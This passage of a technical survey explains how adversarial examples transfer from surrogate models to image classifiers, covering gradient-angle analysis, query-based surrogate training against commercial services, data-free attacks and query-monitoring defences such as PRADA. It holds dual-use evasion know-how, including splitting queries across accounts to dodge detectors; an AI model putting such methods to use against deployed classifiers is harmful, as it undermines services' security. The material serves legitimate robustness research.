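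If an attack on one network works by reversing non-robust features, it should transfer best to the kinds of network that learn those features most easily. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered by the fixed rule to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary network of that architecture. Five architectures provide only modest evidence, but the result links transfer directly to features that the networks share.

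Preetum Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples are just errors of one model. Nakkiran constructed examples designed to fool one network without transferring to others, and found that training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they carried no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than non-robust features, but they see the result as support for their view, because the examples without a useful pattern were the ones that failed to transfer. Attackers who work through a surrogate model cannot exploit such isolated errors, although white-box attackers can.

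*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. It questions whether non-robust features are really useful, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from models trained on labelled pictures. Even if the features are useful only to such models, they could still explain why adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate to a target, since both are usually trained on labelled pictures.

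### How the angle between two gradients limits an attack

Demontis and colleagues worked out how much of an attack's effect survives the step from surrogate to target. Their result uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per input feature that gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. Write *g* for the target's gradient at an input *x* and *ĝ* for the surrogate's. If the attacker adds a small change *δ*, then

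target's loss at (*x* + *δ*) ≈ target's loss at *x* + *δ* · *g*,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The attacker doesn't know *g* and so makes the change that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the change may have length *e* at most, that is

*δ* = *e* × *ĝ* / |*ĝ*|,

a step of length *e* in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. Inserting it into the first formula gives

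rise in the target's loss ≈ *e* × |*g*| × cos *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by *e* × |*g*|. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that an attacker with a surrogate achieves.

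Suppose the step length *e* is 0.1 and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. A white-box attacker takes the step (0.06, 0.08) and raises the loss by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.50. A surrogate with the gradient (4, 3) gives the step (0.08, 0.06), which raises the loss by 0.48 because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96. A surrogate with the gradient (5, 0) gives the step (0.1, 0), which raises it by only 0.30. The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't matter, since only its direction enters the formula. A surrogate with the gradient (−4, 3) would be useless, because its step would not change the target's loss.

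The same rule applies to the spam filter's score, links − length, whose gradient has length √2. The spammer with the wrong surrogate removed three links and added no text, which is a step of length 3 at 45 degrees to the best direction, so the score fell by only 3 × √2 × cos 45° = 3.

For a curved loss, the formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the changes grow. It also depends on how the size of a change is measured. Many image benchmarks limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. An attacker who may change each of the two features by 0.1 needs to know only whether to raise or lower each one. An attack using the surrogate with the gradient (4, 3) then raises the loss by 0.7, as much as a white-box attack, while one using the surrogate with the gradient (5, 0) still raises it by only 0.3.

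### Large gradients and simple surrogates

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, without querying the targets, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used several learning algorithms, each in a simple and a complex version. The simple versions were more strongly regularised, which means training penalised large weights or otherwise limited how closely the model could follow the data. They ran similar tests with Android malware.

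A target's vulnerability depended on the size of its gradient, as the formula predicts. For every algorithm that could be attacked white-box, the complex version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack. The comparison works only within one algorithm, since a logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable model.

Attacks also came closer to white-box success when the angle between the surrogate's gradients and the target's was smaller, because the alterations built on one model then more closely resembled those built on the other. An attacker cannot measure this angle without access to the target, but can make transfer more likely by choosing a simple surrogate. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred better on average, and they worked about as well when the researchers cut the surrogate's training data to a fifth. When the researchers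 retrained surrogates on ten different samples of images, the losses of the complex ones varied more from sample to sample, which supports their warning about complex surrogates.

Older results suggest the same thing, though less clearly. Szegedy and colleagues also built examples against a very strongly regularised linear classifier, and these fooled five other models between 34% and 76% of the time. Examples built against more flexible networks usually fooled other models much less often, but the alterations needed to fool the linear classifier were more than twice as large.

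Demontis and colleagues also traced one shared weakness to the training images. A decision tree's thresholds come from values that occur in the data. Where a pixel was almost always black in one class and lighter in the other, the threshold could end up very close to black. One tree classified any digit as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. An attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree misclassified the digit. The attack changed almost every pixel a little, so it was likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. This made random forests easy to fool, even with examples built on quite different models. Random forests held up much better in Android malware detection, where the attack altered only a few features.

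### What the training data leave to chance

Two networks trained on the same data still learn different decision boundaries. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, attribute the boundary to the data, the learning algorithm and luck. The training examples determine the boundary where they are dense. Where there are few examples, training hardly changes the network's output, and the boundary depends mostly on the random weights the network started with.

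One experiment measured the effect of luck by giving the attacker everything except the target's parameters. It used one surrogate and 100 targets, all trained on the same MNIST images with the same algorithm and architecture but different random starting weights. The attacker built 100,000 adversarial examples against the surrogate from 1,000 test digits. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets. The average was 36% with CIFAR-10 photographs and a larger network. Targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong answer, averaged 2% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10.

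Success also depended on which surrogate the attacker happened to train. Katzir and Elovici built matching examples on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights, and the outcome was the same for 80% of the examples. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and without those it fell to 27%. The 27% understates how similar the surrogates are, because every excluded example was a case of agreement.

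In a final experiment, the attacker knew the MNIST data but not the algorithm, and the targets were random forests. An example fooled 74% of the forests on average, but its success against neural networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success against forests.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that nobody can practically predict whether a particular example will fool a particular target without knowing the target's parameters. They give the example of a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, who would need such a prediction because even a 20% risk of detection would be too high. They therefore consider the danger from transfer much smaller than most researchers believe.

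The experiments support a weaker conclusion. The attack method kept its examples very close to the surrogate's boundary, where transfer is least reliable. In the 2013 study, nearly all examples transferred between networks trained on the same data once the alterations were enlarged. The results were also partly predictable, since the success rate on MNIST depended far more on the original digit than on the alteration. Its standard deviation was 0.02 among examples made from one digit and 0.18 across all examples. An attacker with the training data could train 100 networks, as Katzir and Elovici did, and use only an example that fools most of them. The share it fools is a fair estimate of its chance of fooling another network trained the same way. Success would still not be certain, and very few of Katzir and Elovici's digits reached a success rate of even 80%.

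PDFrate's typical score was easier to predict from the training files, presumably because much of the random variation cancelled out across its many randomised trees. A single network has only one random start, so the effects of that start are not averaged out.

Architecture and training method add to the differences. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on how badly an adversarial example can perform against unseen models. The limit depends on how well the example works on the surrogates, how sharply their loss changes around it, and how much the surrogates differ from the targets as a group. Training on the same data does not remove this last difference. In their example, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches)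 learn from the same dataset but differ substantially in architecture and training.

### Transfer rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks report much higher success rates, but the three below, as is usual, use ImageNet classifiers as both surrogates and targets, so the surrogates share most or all of their training images with the targets.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 attacks and treats transfer between datasets as a separate problem. In the main tests, the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 of its 255 brightness steps. The table shows how often the targets misclassified the altered images under three of the attacks. I-FGSM repeatedly follows the surrogate's gradient. MI-FGSM also carries over part of the direction from earlier iterations. OPS, the most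 successful attack in the comparison, combines gradients from many random variations of the image.

| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other convolutional networks (the same broad type as ResNet-50) | 17.7–36.5% | 37.4–57.9% | 98.6–98.8% |
| Four vision transformers | 7.5–15.7% | 14.5–28.1% | 90.6–97.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 40.6% | 60.9% |
| Four other defences | 5.9–42.3% | 13.3–58.5% | 69.4–98.1% |

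The older attacks transferred about half as well to transformers as to convolutional networks, and OPS almost closed the gap. The figures for the adversarially trained network are misleading because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, including those the network would have given for the unaltered image. The weakest attack scored almost as high as MI-FGSM, so many of these errors probably weren't caused by the attacks.

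Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer the model should give, were harder. L2T, the one with the best average, produced the chosen answer 79% to 89% of the time on the convolutional networks and 42% to 94% on the transformers, but less than 3% of the time against four of the five defences.

The rates also depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual limit of 16 steps spoils images enough to cause errors even in models that share no weakness with the surrogate. They used only images that every model classified correctly beforehand. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fooled three newer networks 71.9% of the time on average under the usual limit. Lowering the limit to 4 steps cut the rate to 14.3%, although the attack still fooled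 the surrogate 96.4% of the time. A plain gradient attack succeeded 2.8% of the time.

Adversarial training protects a model much better against attacks built on some surrogates than on others. *Defense That Attacks* tested four small surrogate architectures and eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, again with a limit of 16 steps. The adversarially trained targets classified 48% of images correctly under attacks built on ordinary surrogates, but only 13% under attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates. Ordinary targets classified 33% and 27% correctly, respectively, so attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against both kinds of target.

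Wang, Zheng and colleagues found signs of this shared weakness in classifiers' gradients. Adversarially trained classifiers of different architectures were sensitive to changes in many of the same pixels, whereas ordinary classifiers had almost no such overlap. However, a plain four-step gradient attack built on one adversarially trained classifier fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. They also tested purifiers, which are filters that clean an image before it reaches the classifier. An attack built on one purifier succeeded against eight others and an undefended classifier 80.4% of the time on average, but the attacker had access to the exact classifier behind the purifiers, which reveals far more than knowing its training data would.

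Even when two models had the same architecture, their training methods could matter more than what they shared. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to craft attacks on an adversarially trained one, and vice versa, using seven attacks with a limit of 4 steps. No attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time on the adversarially trained network or more than 6.4% of the time on the ordinary one.

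## Attacking a classifier without its training data

In most of the transfer experiments above, the attacker had either the target's own training images or a large set of similar labelled images. An attacker with neither can send inputs to the target and train a surrogate on the labels it returns. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used this method against image classifiers hosted by three companies, starting from as few as 100 images. Their attacker didn't know the target's training data, architecture or parameters, and saw only the label the target gave each input, not a confidence score.

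### Building a surrogate from the target's labels

The attacker first collects a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten copies of each digit, and chooses a type of network suited to the task. The attacker then has the target label the inputs and trains a surrogate on the labeled set. With so few examples the surrogate is poor, so the attacker adds a slightly altered copy of every input, has the target label the copies, and trains again on the enlarged set.

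The new inputs can't be arbitrary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise, their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. They therefore took a step from each existing input in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest:

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ {*x* + *λ* · sgn(*J*(*x*)) : *x* in *S*ₙ}.

*S*ₙ is the set of inputs after *n* rounds, and ∪ means the attacker keeps the old inputs alongside the new ones. *J*(*x*) lists, for each pixel, how fast the surrogate's output for the label of *x* rises as that pixel gets brighter. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and *λ* is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). Each round doubles the set, so 100 inputs become 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker needs each label only once, so the total number of queries is also 6,400.

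In the mail filter, suppose the surrogate has learned only that links make a message more likely to be spam and that length makes it less likely. The real filter labels the message (7, 2) as spam. The signs are +1 for links and −1 for length, so steps of size 1 lead to (8, 1), (9, 0) and (10, −1). The last is impossible, and the others are such obvious spam that the spammer learns little from their labels. Steps in the opposite direction lead to (6, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 5). The filter blocks (5, 4) but lets (4, 5) through, so the boundary must lie between them.

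A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), improved the method by reversing the direction of the step every three rounds. After nine rounds, a neural network trained this way gave the same label as a target neural network for 89% of test digits, up from 78%. The researchers suspect that repeated steps in one direction push pixels outside the valid range. They also reduced the number of queries by altering only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the first three rounds. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400, and agreement with the target was still 83%. Researchers still use the original attack for comparison, and *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) includes it among four test attacks.

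### The tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

MetaMind was an online service that trained neural networks on data its customers uploaded. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later they had a 95% accurate target whose design they didn't know. They attacked it with two surrogates, one started from 150 MNIST test images and the other from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

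After six rounds, the MNIST-based surrogate classified only 81% of test digits correctly, and the trackpad surrogate only 67%. MetaMind still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the MNIST-based surrogate and 78.72% of those built on the trackpad surrogate. The trackpad result is better evidence that the attack works without the training data, because the MNIST-based surrogate was built from test images that come from the same source as MetaMind's training images.

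For the attacks on Amazon and Google, the researchers again supplied the training data and started from 100 MNIST test images. They trained two surrogates, a neural network and a logistic regression model. The table shows how often the services misclassified the altered digits. The attacks in the 2,000-query row used both improvements from the companion paper.

| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
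|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the attacks didn't cause all of these errors. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, which may be why a logistic surrogate did so well after only 800 queries. Google didn't disclose its method.

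All three tests allowed large changes to the images. Each pixel could change by 0.3, or about 76 of 255 brightness steps, whereas the recent ImageNet benchmarks usually allow 16. People can still read the digits, but the attack's success depends heavily on how large the changes can be. In a test on a model of their own, Papernot and colleagues found that 85% of examples transferred with changes of 0.5 and only 22% with changes of 0.25. They also never ran the same attack with the real training data, so while the tests show that an attacker can succeed without it, they don't show how much it would have helped.

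### Transfer between different types of model

An attacker who doesn't know the target's algorithm may choose the wrong type of surrogate. The companion paper tested how much this matters by comparing neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which give an input the label of the most similar training example).

In one experiment, researchers trained five models of each of five types on five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. At least 94% of the adversarial examples built to fool one logistic regression model also fooled each of the others. For neural networks the lowest rate was 49%, and the other three types were more resistant.

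Transfer between model types varied much more. An SVM misclassified 91% of the examples built on a logistic model, and a decision tree misclassified 87%. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates from 47% to 89% depending on the surrogate. The neural network was the most resistant, with rates from 0.8% to 38%. A majority vote of five models still misclassified 44% of the examples built on the logistic model. All the models in this comparison were trained on the same 50,000 images, so an attacker with other data might do worse. The rates for examples built on decision trees aren't comparable with the rest, because that attack altered the images far less.

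The choice of surrogate also affects how well an attacker can copy a target through queries. Neural surrogates matched 77% to 83% of the labels from every type of target except the decision tree, where they matched 48%. SVM surrogates could copy other SVMs, but they matched only 12% of the labels from neural and logistic targets, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

### Why queries can replace the training data

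Training data help an evasion attacker because they determine much of the target's decision boundary, but the attacker can also learn that boundary directly from the target's answers. A spammer who pads a message until it gets through learns that the filter misses long spam, just as a spammer who read the eight training messages would.

If the filter also returned probabilities, the spammer could calculate the whole rule. Logistic regression turns a score *s* into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so the spammer can work out the exact score from each probability. Suppose the messages (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) receive probabilities of 50%, 73% and 27%, which correspond to scores of 0, 1 and −1. One extra link raises the score by 1 and one extra hundred words lowers it by 1, so the rule is links − length. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first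 general demonstration, in 2016, that a moderate number of queries is enough to copy simple models closely.

Labels contain less information than probabilities, but an attacker doesn't need much. One of ten possible labels carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 6,400 labels carry less than 3 kilobytes, while the 50,000 training images take up 39 megabytes. The labels are still useful because the attacker can choose inputs where the surrogate is uncertain. Recovering training data from a model is a separate problem. The labels don't identify the training examples, since many other sets of eight messages would have produced the same filter.

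In one respect, the labels a target returns are more useful to an attacker than its training data, because they reflect the weights the target actually has. An attacker who retrains on the original data starts from different random weights and so gets a different network, as in Katzir and Elovici's experiments.

An attack using a surrogate trained on the target's answers can also work better than one using the target's own parameters. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier on alterations of 0.15, then attacked it with alterations of 0.3. A white-box attack that took one step along the target's gradient succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 39% for the same attack built on a surrogate. The training had made the target's gradients misleading but hadn't moved its decision boundary far enough to stop the surrogate attack. When they trained the classifier on alterations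 of 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

### A thousand images and no queries

An attacker can't always see a target's answers. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* tests an attack that sends no queries and uses 1,000 labelled pictures, on average one for each ImageNet class. A surrogate network trained on so few pictures classifies badly, but its first layers, which detect simple patterns such as edges, resemble those of a network trained on the full collection. The attack therefore uses the surrogate's first layer instead of its final answer, altering a picture until that layer's output is close to its output for a picture from another class.

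The first layer still only approximates the target's, so the full version of the attack looks for an alteration that works even after the worst-case small disturbance of the two pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers under these attacks, which all used the same basic search method.

| Attacker's labelled images | Part of the surrogate used | Targets' average accuracy |
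|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | Whole network | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | First layer | 26.7% |
| 1,000 | First layer, allowing for error | 17.4% |
| Full training set (1.2 million) | Whole network | 14.3% |

Having the full training set thus gained the attacker only about 3 percentage points. But the gap depends on the search method. The best attack with the full training set lowered accuracy to 9.7%, nearly 8 points below the best result with 1,000 images. The attacker could change each pixel by 10% of its range, or about 25 brightness steps, and the pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, which closely resembles the training set. The experiment therefore measures how much an attacker gains from having more of the same kind of data.

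With 10,000 such pictures, the attack lowered the target's accuracy to 14.3%, the same as with the full training set. With only two pictures, it lowered accuracy to 39%. Labels hardly mattered, since a surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled pictures lowered accuracy to 18.1%. Against two adversarially trained networks, the attacker with 1,000 pictures did better than the attacker with the full training set, lowering their accuracy to 29% and 26% instead of 48% and 38%. The researchers didn't explain this result. An ordinary surrogate trained on all the data may rely on faint features that adversarially trained networks ignore, whereas changes to simple patterns affect both kinds of network.

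### Surrogates trained on generated images

An attacker without suitable images can generate them. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, together with the surrogate. The target labels the images, and the surrogate learns from those labels. The generator learns to produce varied images that are hard for the surrogate to classify, because the labels of images near the boundary between classes are the most informative. A third network compares the generated images with about 4,000 real photographs of unrelated subjects, such as birds or places, to keep the generator from producing meaningless noise.

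This attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier 75% of the time using only the labels it returned, compared with 27% for the best earlier method tested. Access to the classifier's probabilities raised the rate only to 78%. An attacker who used the 4,000 photographs themselves as queries succeeded 17% of the time, so the photographs alone were a poor substitute for the training data. The attack needs a great many queries, however. Sun and colleagues didn't limit the number, and they left the search for a method that needs fewer to future work. The lightweight attack needs no queries, but it does need a few pictures of the kind the classifier was trained on, which this attack does not.

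Public image generators have since reduced the number of answers an attacker needs from the target. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, asked Stable Diffusion for photos of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained a surrogate on 200,000 of the resulting images. Before they sent the target any queries, the surrogate classified 80.6% of real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with about 93% for the target. With 200,000 queries, its accuracy rose to 87.9%. Surrogates from five older methods that start without data were still close to chance accuracy after 5,000 queries.

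An accurate surrogate alone was not enough to fool the target. Shi and colleagues' attack succeeded 70.8% of the time with 150,000 labels and changes of at most 8 brightness steps. Papernot and colleagues' method succeeded 10.8% of the time in the same test, far below its results on digits, where the alterations were much stronger. Shi and colleagues' success rate rose to 98.7% when the target returned probabilities instead of labels.

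Researchers call such attacks "data-free", but the attacker still benefits from the vast number of pictures the image generator learned from. A public generator is a good replacement for the training data when the images show things like cats and trucks. It would presumably help much less with medical scans or industrial images, which are rarer in public collections.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

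A service can make its classifier harder to copy by limiting how many queries each user may send. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) measured how closely a surrogate could match its target under different limits. The attacker searches for Stable Diffusion images that the target is most uncertain about. The table shows how often the surrogate and the target agreed when the target returned only labels.

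| Queries | Street-number digits (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52.1% | 41.5% | 20.0% |
| 10,000 | 81.5% | 68.9% | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.4% | 83.1% | 59.4% |

A limit of 2,000 queries would therefore have kept the copies poor. But a poor copy may be enough for an evasion attack. Attacks built with the trackpad surrogate fooled MetaMind even though the surrogate misclassified a third of the test digits. A limit also has no effect on the lightweight attack, which sends no queries.

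Other attackers use queries to adjust one particular image until the target misclassifies it. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that forcing a chosen wrong answer usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries when the target returns only labels. In a test on an ImageNet classifier, starting from an alteration made with a public pre-trained model cut the average for one such attack from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed 12 queries or fewer, too few for any practical query limit to prevent the attack.

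Services can also look for suspicious query patterns. One approach flags users who send many similar inputs, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that this may also flag innocent users, such as someone submitting successive frames from a security camera. PRADA, an older detector, checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow an unusual distribution. In Thesia and Suthar's test on CIFAR-10, PRADA reduced their attack's success from 84.9% to 61.2%, but no further, because the generated images looked too much like ordinary traffic.

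Thesia and Suthar's defence cut the rate to 21.6% but lowered accuracy for legitimate users by 1.4 percentage points. It flags inputs on which several smaller models disagree with the main one. It also flags sequences of queries that keep moving in the same direction, as happens when an attacker is searching for the boundary. They tested it only against their own attack, and an attacker who knew about the defence could mix in unrelated queries to hide the direction.

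Attackers can also split their queries between accounts, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out. According to *FlowGuard* (2026), PRADA and a newer detector meant to catch cooperating users both need enough queries from each identity to detect anything. *FlowGuard* also notes that services can mislead a surrogate by returning slightly falsified probabilities, but that this doesn't stop an attacker who uses only the labels.

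## Experiments that vary how much training data attacker and target share

Researchers can directly measure how much the target's training data help an attack by building many pairs of surrogate and target that share different amounts of training data, then comparing how often attacks transfer. Szegedy and colleagues took a first step with their two halves of a digit dataset, but they had only three networks and two levels of overlap. Later researchers varied the overlap in smaller steps or collected the attacker's images from another source. Their results disagree, partly because other things usually changed along with the data.

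### From no shared images to all of them

The most detailed experiment is by Richards and colleagues. Their attacker could not query the target, had one attempt, and didn't know which images the target was trained on or which classes it recognised. The surrogate and the target had the same architecture, and each was trained on half of the original dataset. The pairs of models shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images. At 0% the two models together used the whole dataset, and at 100% both used the same half.

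The researchers also varied how many classes the two models had in common. Each CIFAR-100 model learned 50 of the 100 classes, so a pair could share anything from a few classes to all 50. Combining five levels of shared images with five levels of shared classes gave 25 combinations. For each combination, the researchers trained five new surrogate-target pairs, a total of 250 models for CIFAR-100 alone. The attack followed the surrogate's gradient for up to 1,000 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the same large limit as in Papernot and colleagues' tests. Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, on test images from the shared classes.

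| Dataset | Correlation of success with shared images | Correlation of success with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes, reduced in size) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 1 means that attack success rose in a straight line as overlap increased, and −1 means that it fell in a straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in success that the line accounts for. Shared images therefore account for about two thirds of the variation on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but only a tenth on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the models shared no images than when they shared all of them. Richards and colleagues could not explain this, or why attacks on CIFAR-100 did better when the models had fewer classes in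 common.

Even a high correlation doesn't show how much sharing data helps an attacker. The correlation would be 1 if success rose in equal steps from 20 to 24 points over the five levels of overlap, but also if it rose in equal steps from 20 to 80. The rise also wasn't always steady where the correlation was high. On Mini-ImageNet, attacks lowered accuracy by 35 points when the models shared half their classes and 75% of the images in them, more than in any neighbouring combination, including the one with all of the images.

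The percentages of shared images also overstate the data overlap, because they cover only the classes that both models learned. Two models that share half their classes and 75% of the images in those classes have only 37.5% of their training examples in common. When they share very few classes, going from 0% to 100% shared images barely changes the training sets, which may explain some of the irregularity in the results.

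### Predicting success when the classes differ

The fewer classes the two models shared, the more the results varied between the five runs. Each run picked the shared classes at random, and the researchers measured success only on those classes, so with two shared classes the outcome depends heavily on which two they are.

An attacker with a single attempt has to allow for a below-average result. Suppose that attacks lower accuracy by 40 points on average whether the models share all their classes or only a few, but that the standard deviation is 3 points when they share all and 15 when they share few. An attacker who plans for a result two standard deviations below the average can expect a drop of 34 points in the first case and only 10 in the second.

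Richards and colleagues suspected that their attack relied too much on easy confusions. If a surrogate was trained on two similar breeds of dog, the easiest way to make it misclassify one is to push the picture towards the other. That push may not affect a target that was never trained on the second breed. The researchers therefore wrote a masked version of the attack, so that the finished alteration can't depend on any one wrong class being available. At each of 250 steps, it randomly switches off some of the surrogate's classes before calculating the change to the picture, repeats this with 100 random selections, and averages the results.

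With the masked attack, the number of shared classes hardly affected average success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, while success rose smoothly with the proportion of shared images. A limited test on the full ImageNet showed the same general trend, but the researchers had the resources for only one run per combination. They suggest that an attacker can now test the worst case, using a stand-in target whose training data shares few classes and no images with the attacker's, and treat the result as a lower bound. That bound may not hold if the real target has a different architecture or was trained on images from a source the attacker has never seen. PDFrate's attackers made good forecasts when they had the real training files but poor ones when they used a substitute collection.

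When both Mini-ImageNet models were adversarially trained, attacks reduced the target's accuracy by less, but its accuracy under attack was up to 5.9 points lower than an ordinary target's. This gap grew as the models shared fewer classes, but it had almost no correlation (0.01) with the proportion of images they had in common.

### A fall from 80% to 18%

Missing data seems to have had a much larger effect in the evasion experiments that Suciu and colleagues ran to demonstrate their FAIL model. Their target was a small convolutional network trained on 50,000 MNIST digits. The attack, JSMA, alters pixels until a model gives a chosen wrong answer. They tried it 100 times for each kind of attacker and recorded how often it fooled the attacker's own model and how often it fooled the target.

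| Attacker's model | Attacker's training images | Success on own model | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | The target's 50,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Same design | 35,000 of the target's | 93% | 18% |
| Same design | 40,000 of the target's and 5,000 others | 90% | 18% |
| Same design | 40,000 of the target's and 10,000 others | 96% | 19% |
| One hidden layer fewer | The target's 50,000 | 99% | 10% |
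| Half as many neurons in the fully connected layers | The target's 50,000 | 82% | 20% |

Suciu and colleagues conclude that success "sharply declines with fewer victim training instances available". But attackers with the right network design succeeded 18% or 19% of the time, whether they had 35,000 training images or 50,000. Attackers who had every training image but a slightly different network did no better, at 10% and 20%. With 100 attempts per setting, the difference between 18% and 20% is well within chance.

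In the white-box row, the attacker used the target's own parameters, whereas every other attacker trained a separate network. The experiment didn't include an attacker who retrained the same design on the same 50,000 images. In Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiments, attackers who retrained the target's design on its training data forced a chosen wrong answer on only 2% of the targets. Their attack method was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but retraining alone could account for most of the fall from 80%. Suciu and colleagues also saw, while testing their poisoning attack StingRay, that networks trained on identical data ended up with different parameters.

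The experiment is better evidence that attackers misjudge their chances. All the attackers with separate networks fooled their own model at least 67% of the time but the target at most 20% of the time. Attackers who lacked some of the features did worst. They fooled the target 3% of the time when their surrogate was given only digits with a three-pixel border cropped off, and 7% of the time when the cropped border was six pixels.

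### Images scraped from the web

An outsider who wants to copy an image classifier is more likely to collect new pictures than to obtain 70% of the originals. Jalwana and colleagues downloaded about two million images for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from Google, Flickr and similar services. They trained surrogates on at most 25 of those classes, with about 1,000 images each, after discarding about a quarter of the pictures as irrelevant. They then trained a generator, a network that produces alterations, to fool several surrogates at once, and used its alterations against three ImageNet models.

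Their tests with surrogates trained on ImageNet itself used the same groups of architectures, so the results can be compared row by row. The figures are drops in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Architectures of the surrogates | Scraped images, 14 classes | Scraped images, about two dozen classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
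| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The best scraped surrogates and the ImageNet surrogates differed by only 4 points in the first row and by about 10 in the others.

The number of classes could explain much of that. For the first group of architectures, the drop in accuracy grew from 33.6 to 53.9 points when the number of classes went from two to about two dozen, an increase five times as large as the remaining gap. The ImageNet surrogates also had 1.2 million images to learn from, compared with about 25,000. An attacker could have closed the gaps in both classes and images by training on all two million scraped images, but Jalwana and colleagues didn't test this.

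Another experiment reversed the roles, using ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on the scraped images. The surrogates had more classes and more training data than their targets. Accuracy fell by 27, 59 and 58 points for targets with about two dozen classes, with the architectures in the same order as before. Two of these drops almost match those in the original direction, and one is far smaller. This suggests that a mismatch can reduce an attack's success even when the attacker has the larger dataset. However, models with fewer classes were generally harder to fool in these tests, so the targets' resistance may have offset the attacker's advantage.

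### Two search engines and three mismatches

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) changed the source of the data but kept the task and the amount of data the same. For each of three two-class tasks (bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, men and women), they collected one set of pictures from Bing and another from Google. They kept 10,000 pictures per set after removing duplicates and unsuitable images.

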